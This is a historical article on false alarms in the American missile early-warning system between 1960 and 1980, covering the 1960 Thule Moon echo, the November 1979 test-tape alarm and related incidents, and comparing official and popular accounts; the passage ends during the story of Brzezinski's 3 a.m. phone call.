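# United States early-warning computer false alarms, 1960 to 1980

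## How the American missile warning system worked

Between 1960 and 1980, the American system for detecting a Soviet missile attack gave several false alarms. In October 1960, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, and the system classed them as missiles. In November 1979, a simulated attack appeared on live screens at NORAD, the joint United States and Canadian command that received and assessed warnings of attack on North America. In June 1980, a faulty chip put false missile counts into messages from NORAD to other headquarters. Officers recognised each alarm as false before anyone launched a weapon, though in June 1980 bomber crews had already started their engines.

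Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense during the later alarms, assured President Jimmy Carter that human safeguards would keep a false warning from leading to anything irreversible. But the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) relates that Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, later traced the alarms to deeper faults in the design of the command system. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of which officers saw which data, how it reached them, and what they had the power to do about it.

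### From sensor to screen

After the June 1980 alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described a system with three parts: sensors that detected launches, computers and communication lines that processed and carried the data, and command posts where officers decided what the data meant.

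Warning satellites would have reacted first, by detecting the heat of a burning rocket motor. Software compared each heat signature with those of Soviet missiles seen earlier. Radars on the ground would then have picked up the missile itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of northern radars, covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) coming from the Soviet Union. A newer radar type called Pave Paws covered submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) fired from the Atlantic or the Pacific, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico. Another radar, Cobra Dane, was at Shemya, Alaska. PARCS, the last radar in the sequence, would have detected ICBMs only in the final phase of their flight.

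An ICBM took about 30 minutes from launch to impact. According to the National Security Archive, the satellites could give 25 to 30 minutes of warning, while BMEWS alone could give about 15 because the missile had to climb into the radars' view. For SLBMs, Hart and Goldwater wrote in their unclassified text only that the warning time could be short. Coastal radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes. A submarine attack could also have destroyed many of the ground sensors and command posts, leaving the country largely dependent on the aircraft that had taken off in time. Much of the procedure described below therefore aimed to get aircraft ready within minutes, before anyone could be sure that an attack was real.

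Data from the sensors went to NORAD's command post, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The computers there made up the 427M system, which arrived years late and over budget. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, counted 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions in it. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) divides the system into three segments. The first, a communications segment, received every incoming message, converted it to a usable format and routed it onward. One of its two computers handled live data while the other ran as a backup. GAO considered this segment the most critical because everything entering or leaving the system passed through it. The second, the NORAD Computer System, turned sensor data into missile warnings and displayed them. The third tracked satellites and debris in orbit and predicted where falling objects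 would land.

In testimony printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Failures of the North American Air Defense Command's (NORAD's) Attack Warning Systems* (1981), Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, explained the last step, sending a warning out of the mountain. A device called a multiplexer took the output of the main NORAD computer, arranged it for transmission over a communications line and added the information that receiving sites needed to identify and interpret the message, but did no analysis. NORAD also sent filler messages down the same lines all day so that the receiving sites could tell that the lines were working.

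Those people sat in three other command posts. One was at the Nebraska headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon and its alternate (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

### Direct lines and lines through NORAD

The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to NORAD, SAC and the two military command centers at the same time. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three command posts, so a duty officer at SAC had two separate displays of any submarine attack, one computed directly from the sensor data and one from NORAD. All other sensors, including BMEWS and PARCS, reported only to NORAD, and the other posts saw only the results from NORAD's computers.

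With this arrangement, an error arising inside NORAD would show up on one of SAC's displays but not the other. Brown thought this had mattered in November 1979. In his account, which Odom (1979) forwarded for the President in *NORAD False Alarm*, the direct paths let officers at SAC and the NMCC notice anomalies within sixty seconds. For an ICBM attack, though, SAC could check only the satellite data independently, because the radar data reached it through NORAD's computers.

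The designers' main protection against error was a rule called dual phenomenology, under which an attack should show up on two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. Infrared satellites detect heat, and various things in the atmosphere and on the ground can resemble a rocket motor. Radar detects solid objects. A natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause a matching one in the other a few minutes later, at the place a real missile would have reached by then.

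The order in which sensors detected a missile also helped show whether an alarm was real. On 21 June 1978, a computer error in the PARCS radar system set off a seven-minute emergency call. William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told Brzezinski about it the same day. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, considered an attack very unlikely from the start because PARCS was one of the last sensors that should have detected anything. Satellites and BMEWS should have detected a real ICBM first.

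Dual phenomenology protects against false readings from a sensor. It gives less protection against a fault in the computers or multiplexer that handle the data afterward, because such a fault can make both kinds of evidence appear on a screen when no sensor has detected anything. An officer can discover that sort of error only by checking the sensors directly instead of relying on the processed display, or by telephoning somebody who can.

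In 1960 the missile warning system relied on radar alone. The radar at Thule, Greenland, was the first BMEWS site, and warning satellites, which provided infrared readings to compare with radar tracks, did not arrive until the early 1970s. The Cheyenne Mountain complex opened in 1966, and NORAD began to link its warning systems into a single network only in 1972. The older system had fewer places where an error could enter, but officers who doubted the radar had to rely on other kinds of knowledge.

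### Three levels of conference

When a sensor picked up something that might be a missile, duty officers at the four command posts joined a telephone conference. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference.

The first level was the *missile display conference*, in which duty officers compared their data. The call ended when the NORAD commander judged whether the evidence showed a threat to North America. If a threat seemed possible, the next step was a *threat assessment conference*, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first measures to help forces survive an attack. The highest level was the *missile attack conference*, which included the President. Nobody had convened one as of the senators' report in October 1980.

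The first level of call was the missile display conference. Officers held 1,544 routine ones in 1979, about four a day, and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, nearly twelve a day. They convened another 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America.

Hart and Goldwater attributed all 3,703 routine calls either to a real physical event that a sensor had detected or to a change in the sensors' position or set-up. Satellites sensitive enough to detect every missile launch also detect many other events, and duty officers used the conferences to sort them. The large totals therefore reflect how much practice the officers had with ambiguous sensor data, and are almost no guide to how often a computer or communications device generated a false warning. NORAD kept no records of those errors before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that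 there were two or three a year.

Few calls reached the second level. The senators listed four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980:

- **3 October 1979.** A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, built to detect SLBMs, picked up a rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a launch and an impact.
- **9 November 1979.** Simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system.
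- **15 March 1980.** The Soviet Union launched four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training, and the early track of one of them was unusual.
- **3 June 1980.** A bad chip in a communications computer produced false indications of an attack.

GAO counted a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980, when the same chip failed again. The senators' count, which leaves it out, is probably right, because *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, informed Brzezinski that the alarm had not reached the level of a threat assessment conference. Such conferences also took place before 1979, and the PARCS error of June 1978 led to the third of that year.

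### The alerts of 3 October 1979 and 15 March 1980

Two of the four conferences began with a sensor that had detected, or seemed to have detected, a real object.

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the NMCC telephoned Odom and put him into a threat assessment conference, which he described to Brzezinski later that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom 1979). One of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the coast of Oregon. Odom thought the procedures required the Pentagon duty officer to start another kind of emergency call, a NUCFLASH, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and General David Jones, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

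Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the four or five minutes left. He wrote that he could have connected the President at once, but that the uncertain data would have given the President no basis for a confident decision. His memorandum also qualifies the senators' description of who took part. If a NUCFLASH call was needed to bring in General Jones, the Chairman, he was not on the line that morning, and a threat assessment conference did not always include officials as senior as the senators' example suggests.

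The cause is less certain than the official list suggests. Two days after the alert, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported no sign of a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object could have produced the track, but further investigation had made that look "less probable", and the radar's software should have distinguished such an object from a missile. He thought the cause might never be known. A year later, Hart and Goldwater gave the rocket body as the cause without saying what had resolved the doubt. They may have had a later analysis. Their explanation is plausible, since Odom mentioned that PARCS had tracked a decaying space object with high confidence only a few weeks earlier, but it remains only probable. The radar that produced the track was an old model, and a Pave Paws radar in California soon replaced it.

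Real missiles caused the alert of March 1980. Soviet launches from the Kurils were routine, but the duty officers were worried by one missile's "threat fan", the area where it might land given its direction and trajectory so far. The fan is wide early in a flight because a short track is consistent with many end points. This one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, put the start of the conference at 9:32 p.m. on 14 March in Washington, which was already 15 March by Greenwich time. It ended five minutes later, when the tracks showed that the missiles would land on the Kamchatka peninsula, inside the Soviet Union. Odom wrote of two missiles, while the senators counted four. He thought that the officers might have avoided the conference, but that convening it had been prudent.

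More warning sensors would not have prevented this alert. Even if all the satellites and radars had detected the missiles, operators could not have determined where the missiles were going without a few more minutes of tracking.

### Protective steps and attack orders

According to Odom's timings for March 1980, the armed forces began to react before the conference started at 9:32 p.m. SAC changed its readiness at 9:30. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the President could direct forces if headquarters on the ground were destroyed, started to roll at 9:32.

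Until June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of a missile attack, without waiting for a conference. Crews then ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and shut them down if the warning proved false. A threat assessment conference could add further measures, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. These steps used fuel and interrupted crews' sleep, and other countries might notice them, but an officer could reverse each one with another order. Hart and Goldwater defended the practice, arguing that aircraft had only a few minutes to escape and that moving crews to their bombers did not automatically lead to sending them on an attack.

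An order to use nuclear weapons took a different path. It had to begin with the National Command Authorities, whom the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1979) defined in their emergency procedures as the President and the Secretary of Defense, or their deputies and successors. It then went through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to the commanders who would carry it out. The 1984 edition of the procedures states that the President grants the release of nuclear weapons. It also refers to separate terms of release for the Aerospace Defense Command, an American command that the NORAD commander also headed, so he had a role in the control of nuclear weapons, although NORAD's computers did not. A warning on their screens could not send bombers to attack. Hart and Goldwater stressed that this required many further steps, all controlled by senior civilian and military leaders. The pressure on those leaders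 would have been greatest if they had been considering launch under attack, which meant firing American missiles before incoming ones destroyed them.

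## The Moon echo at Thule, October 1960

The Moon alarm came on 5 October 1960, only days after the radars at Thule began operating. Two official studies each cover it in a single paragraph. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* gives the Air Force's account, and *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, was written for the Defense Department in 1975. Both accounts are much less dramatic than those in magazines and popular books.

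### An unfinished system

Thule had four fixed antennas, each a curved reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna swept narrow beams from side to side every few seconds to produce two fans of radar energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. Computers could then use its position, course and speed to estimate where it would come down.

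The site did not yet have a working tracking radar. Early plans had included tracking radars to follow suspicious objects and, according to Ray, reduce the rate of false alarms. A spending limit had delayed them, and construction of Thule's only tracker began in the month of the alarm. The scanning radars still needed final calibration. RCA, the main contractor, employed about 700 people to run and support the site.

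NORAD's operations center was then in a windowless three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. A new display there was meant to show where missiles had taken off, where they would land, the minutes left until the next impact, and the current alarm level. Ray wrote that the data links from Thule were completed in December 1960, and the Air Force did not declare the site fit for automatic operation until the end of January 1961. Wainstein and colleagues wrote that Air Force headquarters had turned down plans to send Thule's data directly to SAC.

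On 5 October the rising Moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time. Ray wrote that the system first reported an object in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, one in the upper fan. It predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues also reported that the system predicted no impacts, and added that SAC treated the alarm as false too. They mentioned echoes in only one fan.

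The lack of impact points was good evidence against an attack, since the purpose of the two fans was to let a computer extend a missile's path to the ground. The slow climb would have been another clue, because a missile that flies for only about half an hour would not take 20 minutes to get from one fan to the other. But neither study records how long the officers took to decide, and they may have dismissed the alarm before the second report. The 20-minute figure is also a little odd, because the Moon climbs less than four degrees an hour at Thule's latitude and should have taken most of an hour to cover the gap. Either the figure is rough or the radars picked up the Moon's strong echo well away from the centre of their beams.

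### Why the Moon appeared to be close

A pulse radar measures distance by timing. It transmits a short burst of radio energy, listens for an echo, and then transmits again. If an echo arrives after a time *t*, the object that returned it is at a distance

*R = ct / 2*

where *c* is the speed of light, and the 2 allows for the journey out and back.

The timing has to start from the right pulse. An ordinary echo carries no label to show which pulse produced it, and a simple radar times every echo from the most recent one. This works as long as the echo returns before the next pulse goes out. As the training text *Ambiguous Returns* explains, the time from one pulse to the next is the reciprocal of the pulse rate *f*. The greatest distance that the radar can measure without confusion is therefore

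*R*max *= c / 2f*

An object beyond this distance can still return an echo, but the radar will time the echo from a later pulse and report a range that is too short.

ArmsNet, an online catalogue of military equipment, lists a rate of 27 pulses a second for the AN/FPS-50, the type of scanning radar at Thule. This is a weak source, and the entry may describe the radar after a modernisation in 1971, but the figure fits the original design. At that rate, pulses are 37 milliseconds apart, and the radar can measure distances without ambiguity up to about 5,550 kilometres, or 3,000 nautical miles. *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), published in Electronics World two months before the alarm, gave the same distance as the design range of the Thule radars.

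The Moon is on average 384,400 kilometres away. A pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, and in that time the radar would have sent out another 69 pulses. Timed from the last of them, the echo would have appeared to come from a distance of

384,400 − (69 × 5,552) ≈ 1,300 kilometres

That range is well inside the region where the radar was supposed to find missiles. The result depends heavily on exactly where the Moon was, so it can't be taken as the range that appeared on 5 October. The Moon's distance varies by about 50,000 kilometres over its orbit, enough for the false range to run from zero to 5,550 kilometres about nine times.

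The Moon returned a usable signal despite its distance because it is so large. The strength of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object at the Moon's distance returns an echo about 35 million times weaker than the same object would at 5,000 kilometres. But the Moon is nearly 3,500 kilometres across, and its face has an area of more than nine trillion square metres. That area more than makes up for the distance, even though the Moon reflects only a small part of the radio energy that reaches it.

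The Moon's size may also explain why the system reported many objects. Echoes from the edge of the Moon travel about 1,700 kilometres farther each way than echoes from the centre of its face, so the echo of a single pulse is spread over a wide span of apparent range. The sweeping beams would also have crossed the Moon repeatedly. Military Wiki attributes the concern at the time to the large amount of data, even though there was no impact prediction.

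Neither official study explains why the computer failed to predict impacts. One possible reason is that the Moon's distance from Thule changes by less than 200 metres a second, while an ICBM travels several kilometres a second. If the computer used the false range, it would have registered an almost stationary object roughly a thousand kilometres away, which would not have matched any missile's path.

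### The repair

Time's *Reaching for the Moon* profiles Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who managed the BMEWS project. In its account, someone telephoned Holmes at home in Moorestown, New Jersey, and described the signals, and he realised that the pulses had gone past the Soviet Union and hit the Moon. The story is plausible, since a radar engineer would immediately understand the 2.6-second delay, but it comes from an admiring portrait and the official studies do not mention it.

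Engineers then installed what Ray called a permanent "fix", which kept Moon echoes out of the computer. Wainstein and colleagues described it as improved gating, which filters out unwanted signals before they are processed as targets. According to Military Wiki, the modified equipment identified Moon echoes by their long delay.

The engineers must have added another step, because the radar originally could not distinguish a delay of 2.6 seconds from one of a few milliseconds. Radar engineers can solve this problem in several ways. They can vary the interval between pulses, so that the apparent range of an echo from an old pulse jumps about while that of a real nearby target stays steady. They can change the transmitting frequency from time to time, so that an old echo returns on a different frequency from the one in use. They can also calculate where the Moon is and ignore signals from that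 direction, which leaves a small blind spot. The two studies do not specify which method the engineers chose. The fix took only a few weeks, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

### What popular accounts added

Newspapers reported the incident about two months later. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, traced the story through Edmund Berkeley's book *The Computer Revolution* to press reports of December 1960, the earliest in the *Manchester Guardian Weekly* of 1 December. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, cited a *New York Times* report of 8 December and an April 1961 *Reader's Digest* article by J. C. Hubbell titled "You are under attack!" Many of the details that writers still repeat probably come from these few publications.

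One of those details is that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Borning gave the figure in 1987 and Wright repeated it in 2015. Borning cited Berkeley, Hubbell and the *New York Times* together for the passage, so the number may well date from 1960 or 1961, but neither official study contains it. Ray lists an alarm level and a threat summary among the things the NORAD display could show, but not a percentage. The figure may have been somebody's description of alarm level five. *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book about computers, describes a panel of five lights on which the fifth meant that hostile objects were quite likely on their way. There is no good reason to think that a computer at NORAD calculated this probability.

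The reported number of missiles has grown in some retellings. While John F. Kennedy was President, Time reviewed a television re-creation of the alarm and wrote of "more than a hundred" unknown objects. Commonplace Facts (2025) gives nearly a thousand, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives dozens. The two official studies give no count. *Moths to the Flame* adds that there were more missiles than the Soviet Union possessed, which officers could have taken as a sign of error. Even "more than a hundred" would have raised that suspicion, because American intelligence had forecast about 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960. But without an official count, it is impossible to know whether anyone reasoned this way.

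Ray confirms that the alarm reached the highest level on NORAD's warning scale, which was separate from the readiness of the nuclear forces. Popular writers often confuse the two. Time's profile of Holmes describes bombers "poised on the runways", and *Moths to the Flame* has SAC going to full readiness. The most extreme version is in a 1973 book by Marc Ian Barasch, which Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, quotes on its website. Barasch wrote that aircraft took off, crews fuelled missiles, and an officer recalled that fingers were "definitely placed on buttons". He also called the Greenland radar White Alice, the name of a communications network in Alaska. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the statement by Wainstein and colleagues that SAC treated the alarm as false, although some crews may have prepared to move during the first few minutes.

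The story of the cut cable has two versions. In Smith's, people had already recognised the Moon problem, but an attempt to override the system failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Smith cited Berkeley and a 1985 book by Daniel Ford. *Moths to the Flame* says that the staff at Thule knew the system was faulty but could not warn anyone because the cable was cut. Neither official study reports a break on 5 October, so the claim is unconfirmed. Ray shows that a break would have mattered, because Thule's main link was a submarine cable to Newfoundland and its alternative radio route was not fully operational until September 1961. He also mentions later cuts in BMEWS cables, but he blames fishing trawlers for them. An iceberg could have cut the line that day, but only if it did so after the false data had reached Colorado or if the data had travelled by another route.

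In the most familiar part of the story, the deputy commander of NORAD asks where Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, is. According to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of Canada, put the question to the intelligence chief, Brigadier General Harris Hull. Hull answered that Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon called off the alert. In 1985, Smith had already listed Khrushchev's visit among several reasons for doubting the alarm, along with the lack of international tension and the newness of the radar. He cited Berkeley for the alarm as a whole, so this detail too may have come from the early press reports.

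Khrushchev was in New York that week, and an officer could sensibly have asked about him. But the official studies attribute the doubt to the missing impact predictions and do not mention him. In Time's review of the television programme, written within about three years of the alarm, the commander also decides after the computers show no launch point and no impact points. The technical reason is therefore much better supported, but both could be true, since Slemon could have asked about Khrushchev while others were looking at the display.

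Accounts differ on who was in charge. Commonplace Facts names Colonel Robert Gould as acting commander. *Moths to the Flame* says an unnamed Canadian air marshal contacted Thule, which fits Slemon. Both may be right if Gould was the senior officer on duty when the alarm began and Slemon took over when he arrived. The official studies name nobody. *Moths to the Flame* is unreliable about the scene, because it puts the officers and a party of visiting business people under Cheyenne Mountain, in a complex that did not open for another six years.

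### An echo that the designers had left out

In its requirements of November 1957, the Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it had not listed the Moon as a possible source.

The radar worked as its builders intended, transmitting pulses, receiving genuine echoes and timing them correctly from the latest pulse. But the designers had based the timing on a mistaken assumption that nothing more than 3,000 nautical miles away would return an echo strong enough to matter. Smith described this as a mismatch between the designers' model and the world, not a failure of the program to follow the model. Borning classed it as an error of specification. Both pointed out that a mathematical proof of the software's correctness would not have helped, because such a proof only compares a program with its specification, and the specification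 did not account for the Moon.

Smith did not think the designers had been careless, since nobody can list everything that a complicated system will encounter. That defence is fair in general but weaker here, because engineers already knew that radar could detect the Moon. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, DDR&E (1961), wrote that such an echo had been considered remarkable a few years earlier, but that the new high-powered transmitters now produced them in large numbers. The designers had apparently not considered what their radars, some of the most powerful in the world, would detect besides missiles.

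Other omissions emerged as Thule kept operating. Electrical interference from vehicles near the antennas produced false reports, as did signal generators that technicians used to service the receivers. The staff fitted suppressors to the vehicles and moved the generators into screened rooms. Satellites and satellite fragments then set off alarms by crossing both radar fans, as a missile would, until engineers modified the equipment in July 1961.

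## The test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. The data came from a recording that NORAD's staff used for testing, and the warning computers sent it to the other command posts as if it had come from sensors. Unlike the Thule alarm, this one did not start with radar detecting a real object. Because the recording realistically simulated an attack, the display looked much more convincing than a random error would have.

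### How the recording got into the live system

USENIX's *Epic Incidents of History*, a set of slides from a talk about computer failures, describes the fault step by step. The slides are a secondary source and don't cite a reference for each step, but their reading list includes Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* and a collection of declassified documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020.

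That morning, NORAD's officers were preparing for a test later in the day, using a Message Generator Recorder to feed recorded messages into the communications segment of the 427M system. They had run tests this way since 1978. The segment's two computers were in "hot/shadow mode", the slides' term for both processing the same data, so the backup computer did not give the officers a separate place to work.

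The messages on the first tape were tagged as test data. When the recorder and the communications segment failed to connect properly, the officers tried a second tape, known as the "NJ scenario", whose messages had no tag. They had used this tape before to show that untagged data would override data with a test tag. The rule was probably meant to give messages from the sensors precedence if a real attack began during a test. But it also meant that the computers treated any untagged message as real, wherever it came from.

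After the officers put on the second tape, the equipment behaved ambiguously. They did not think the recorder was connected, but it transmitted the data anyway. According to the slides, there is no evidence that anyone started the transmission by hand.

Meanwhile, a circuit that carried satellite data through Buckley Air Force Base in Colorado briefly dropped out, and the recorder happened to be connected to a backup line. Messages on the circuit were numbered in order. The last one from Buckley was 001, and the first one on the tape was 002. A computer that checked the numbers for gaps would have found none and accepted the tape as a continuation of the satellite data. The communications segment then sent out a warning of 1,400 missiles.

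The matching numbers may have been less of a coincidence than they seem. A test tape would naturally start with a low number, and if the satellite circuit restarted its count after each interruption, low numbers would have been common there too. The slides don't explain how the count worked.

### Why "the wrong tape" is too simple

According to the National Security Archive, software that was testing the 427M computers moved "inexplicably" into the regular warning display. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported instead that somebody at NORAD had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive called a distortion. Writers have repeated the newspapers' version ever since. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, an article for the American broadcaster PBS, wrote of a training tape "inadvertently inserted" into the warning computer. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm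 that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blamed a technician for the same mistake. The USENIX slides open with a one-line version in which an officer puts simulation data into the warning system.

The press version is partly right. If the slides are right, an officer did put on a tape without test tags, and tagged data would have been much less likely to fool anyone. But the officers meant to play a test tape on a test device that they believed was not connected. The tape caused an alarm only because the recorder unexpectedly transmitted and its messages entered the live data.

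NORAD was testing new software on the computers used to detect an attack, so the alarm cannot be blamed only on a careless operator. At a briefing at NORAD after the alarm, Senator Hart asked why it had allowed such testing. Lieutenant General Bruce Brown and his colleagues replied that NORAD had recommended a separate computer for testing, but that the request had been turned down for "lack of funds". The money for an off-site test facility came only after the alarm.

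NORAD gave the investigation to an Operations Review Board, which worked much like an aircraft accident board. After four months of tests and analysis, General James Hartinger, by then the NORAD commander, sent the board's report to the Air Force Chief of Staff. In his covering letter of 14 March, Hartinger (1980) explained that NORAD had delayed the report for a final test on 14 February. That test, like the earlier ones, showed that the recorder's "precise mode of failure" on 9 November "could not be replicated". He did not know whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

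Hartinger confirmed in his letter that the Message Generator Recorder failed. His letter also means that the sequence in the slides is a reconstruction that nobody had managed to confirm by reproducing the fault. This is a serious gap in the inquiry, since engineers who can't reproduce a fault can't directly show that they have repaired it. NORAD had to rely on controlling when and how anyone connected test equipment to the live system.

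Defense Secretary Harold Brown was more confident than this evidence allowed. In the report that Odom forwarded for President Carter on 21 November, Brown wrote that the possibility of a recurrence "has been eliminated". He reasoned that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating it in advance and warning everyone concerned. Hartinger also wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

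But test data had entered the live system twice more by the time Hartinger signed his letter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at the new Pave Paws radar in the west, which was not yet in service, when its computer classed one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, NORAD was testing the 427M system with data from a warning satellite. An operator at the satellite's ground station in Australia set a switch incorrectly, and test data went out as real. William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, blamed the second error on somebody at Buckley giving Australia the wrong instruction.

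A NORAD general was monitoring the test on both days, and officers quickly recognised the errors. They held missile display conferences, and no forces reacted. On 6 March all participants had received 72 hours' notice, and NORAD had switched on lights to show a test was in progress. So the precautions Brown had described to Carter helped officers recognise test data but, contrary to his claim, did not keep it out of the live system.

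### From the first display to the dismissal

Brown's report is the fullest official account of what happened after the missiles appeared on the screens. The system automatically sent the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's operations staff could not immediately tell that it was false, and they started the alerting and checking procedures for a mass missile raid. In the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations at the NMCC convened a threat assessment conference, which began within about a minute, according to USENIX.

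Officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies within a minute because they had direct lines from the sensors, and NORAD's staff began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. The warning satellites and their communications were working normally but had produced no displays to match the launches. NORAD's screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight, but the working radars had detected none. According to the slides, the times in the simulated attack also did not match the actual time of day.

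Brown's figure of more than 200 doesn't conflict with the total of 1,400, since he was counting only SLBMs. His statement that the satellite communications were normal is harder to reconcile with the slides, which show that a satellite circuit dropped out. Perhaps the interruption was too short for him to mention, or it affected only the line into NORAD and left the direct lines to SAC and the NMCC working.

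While officers checked the sensors, ten fighters took off to defend North America against bombers. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington, without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board.

Officials gave different reasons for the fighters' departure. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which told American diplomats what to say to NATO allies, attributed it to an earlier alert. It also said that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and that commanders recalled them within a few minutes. The National Security Archive notes that Sagan later pointed out there had been no earlier alert. According to the slides, the fighters were ordered only to get ready, but some took off because of poor communications. Brown's report fits the slides better than the telegram. He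 listed the fighters and the airborne command post among the matters that needed correction, and told Carter that the Defense Department was reviewing the procedures for launching both.

The conference dismissed the warning in less than six minutes, by Brown's count. The State Department used the same figure, and according to the slides, the NORAD commander decided after about six minutes. But the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, and the National Security Archive put eight minutes in the headline of its 2020 collection.

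The two figures may refer to different events. During these conferences, NORAD's officers formally reported how much confidence they had in the system and whether they thought North America was under attack. The officers on the call could easily have agreed within six minutes that the warning was false, and NORAD could have delivered its formal assessment two minutes later. Brown had a reason to prefer the shorter time, but he would not have needed to invent it. The Air Force Historical Foundation also reports that the test data ran for only three minutes, so the false messages had probably stopped well before either decision.

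The sources conflict more seriously over what NORAD decided. According to the Archive's headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". The Air Force Historical Foundation wrote that NORAD was confident that "no strategic attack was underway". The Foundation's entry is short and dates the film *WarGames* to 1980, three years too early, so it is not a strong source by itself. But the rest of the evidence supports it on this point.

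Brown told Carter that the conference had "conclusively" judged the threat to be spurious, and that officers had therefore not gone on to a missile attack conference, which would have brought in the President. NORAD's briefers told Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. If NORAD had formally reported an attack in progress at the eighth minute, the officers on the call would have had to ignore the report or go to the President. They didn't go to the President, and nobody seems to have mentioned such a report to Hart or Carter afterwards. The headline most likely comes from a mistake in copying or reading the original record. NORAD reported its assessments as levels of confidence, and a statement that it had no confidence that an attack was under way would mean the opposite if someone missed the word "no".

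### Whether nuclear forces went on alert

Brown wrote that no aircraft with nuclear weapons had been activated and that nobody had ordered "increased alert measures" for any nuclear forces. The State Department told the allies that no strategic nuclear unit had taken any step towards a higher alert.

Later writers have often claimed the opposite. Kimball (2019) wrote for the Arms Control Association that American bombers and missiles "went on full alert". According to Wright, missile crews went to a higher state of alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Forden made a narrower claim, that the underground launch centers for Minuteman ICBMs received a preliminary warning of a massive attack.

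Forden and Brown can both be right, because a launch crew can receive a warning without being ordered to change its readiness. The claims about bombers and a full alert do contradict Brown. His account is open to question because he wanted to reassure Carter, but he gave it to him in a top-secret document soon after the alarm, and admitted in it that the fighters and the airborne command post had taken off. The later writers may have confused this alarm with the one in June 1980, when SAC's crews did go to their bombers and start the engines.

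SAC had standing instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of an attack, so it is strange that 1,400 missiles on the screen produced no reaction. This still counts against Brown's denial, and he did not explain why SAC had held back. Perhaps the duty officer saw within seconds that the direct lines from the sensors showed nothing, and waited. The denial is probably accurate, though a log from SAC's command post would be better evidence.

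### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about the November 1979 false alarm takes place in the bedroom of Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who had worked on the National Security Council staff and later ran the CIA, heard it from Brzezinski and published it in his 1996 memoir, *From the Shadows*. The National Security Archive quotes the passage.

In this account, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. The President would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Brzezinski asked Odom to call back with confirmation and to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called again and reported 2,200 missiles. One minute before Brzezinski was going to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that the other warning systems had not reported any launches. Brzezinski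 had not woken his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead in half an hour. Gates added that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer.

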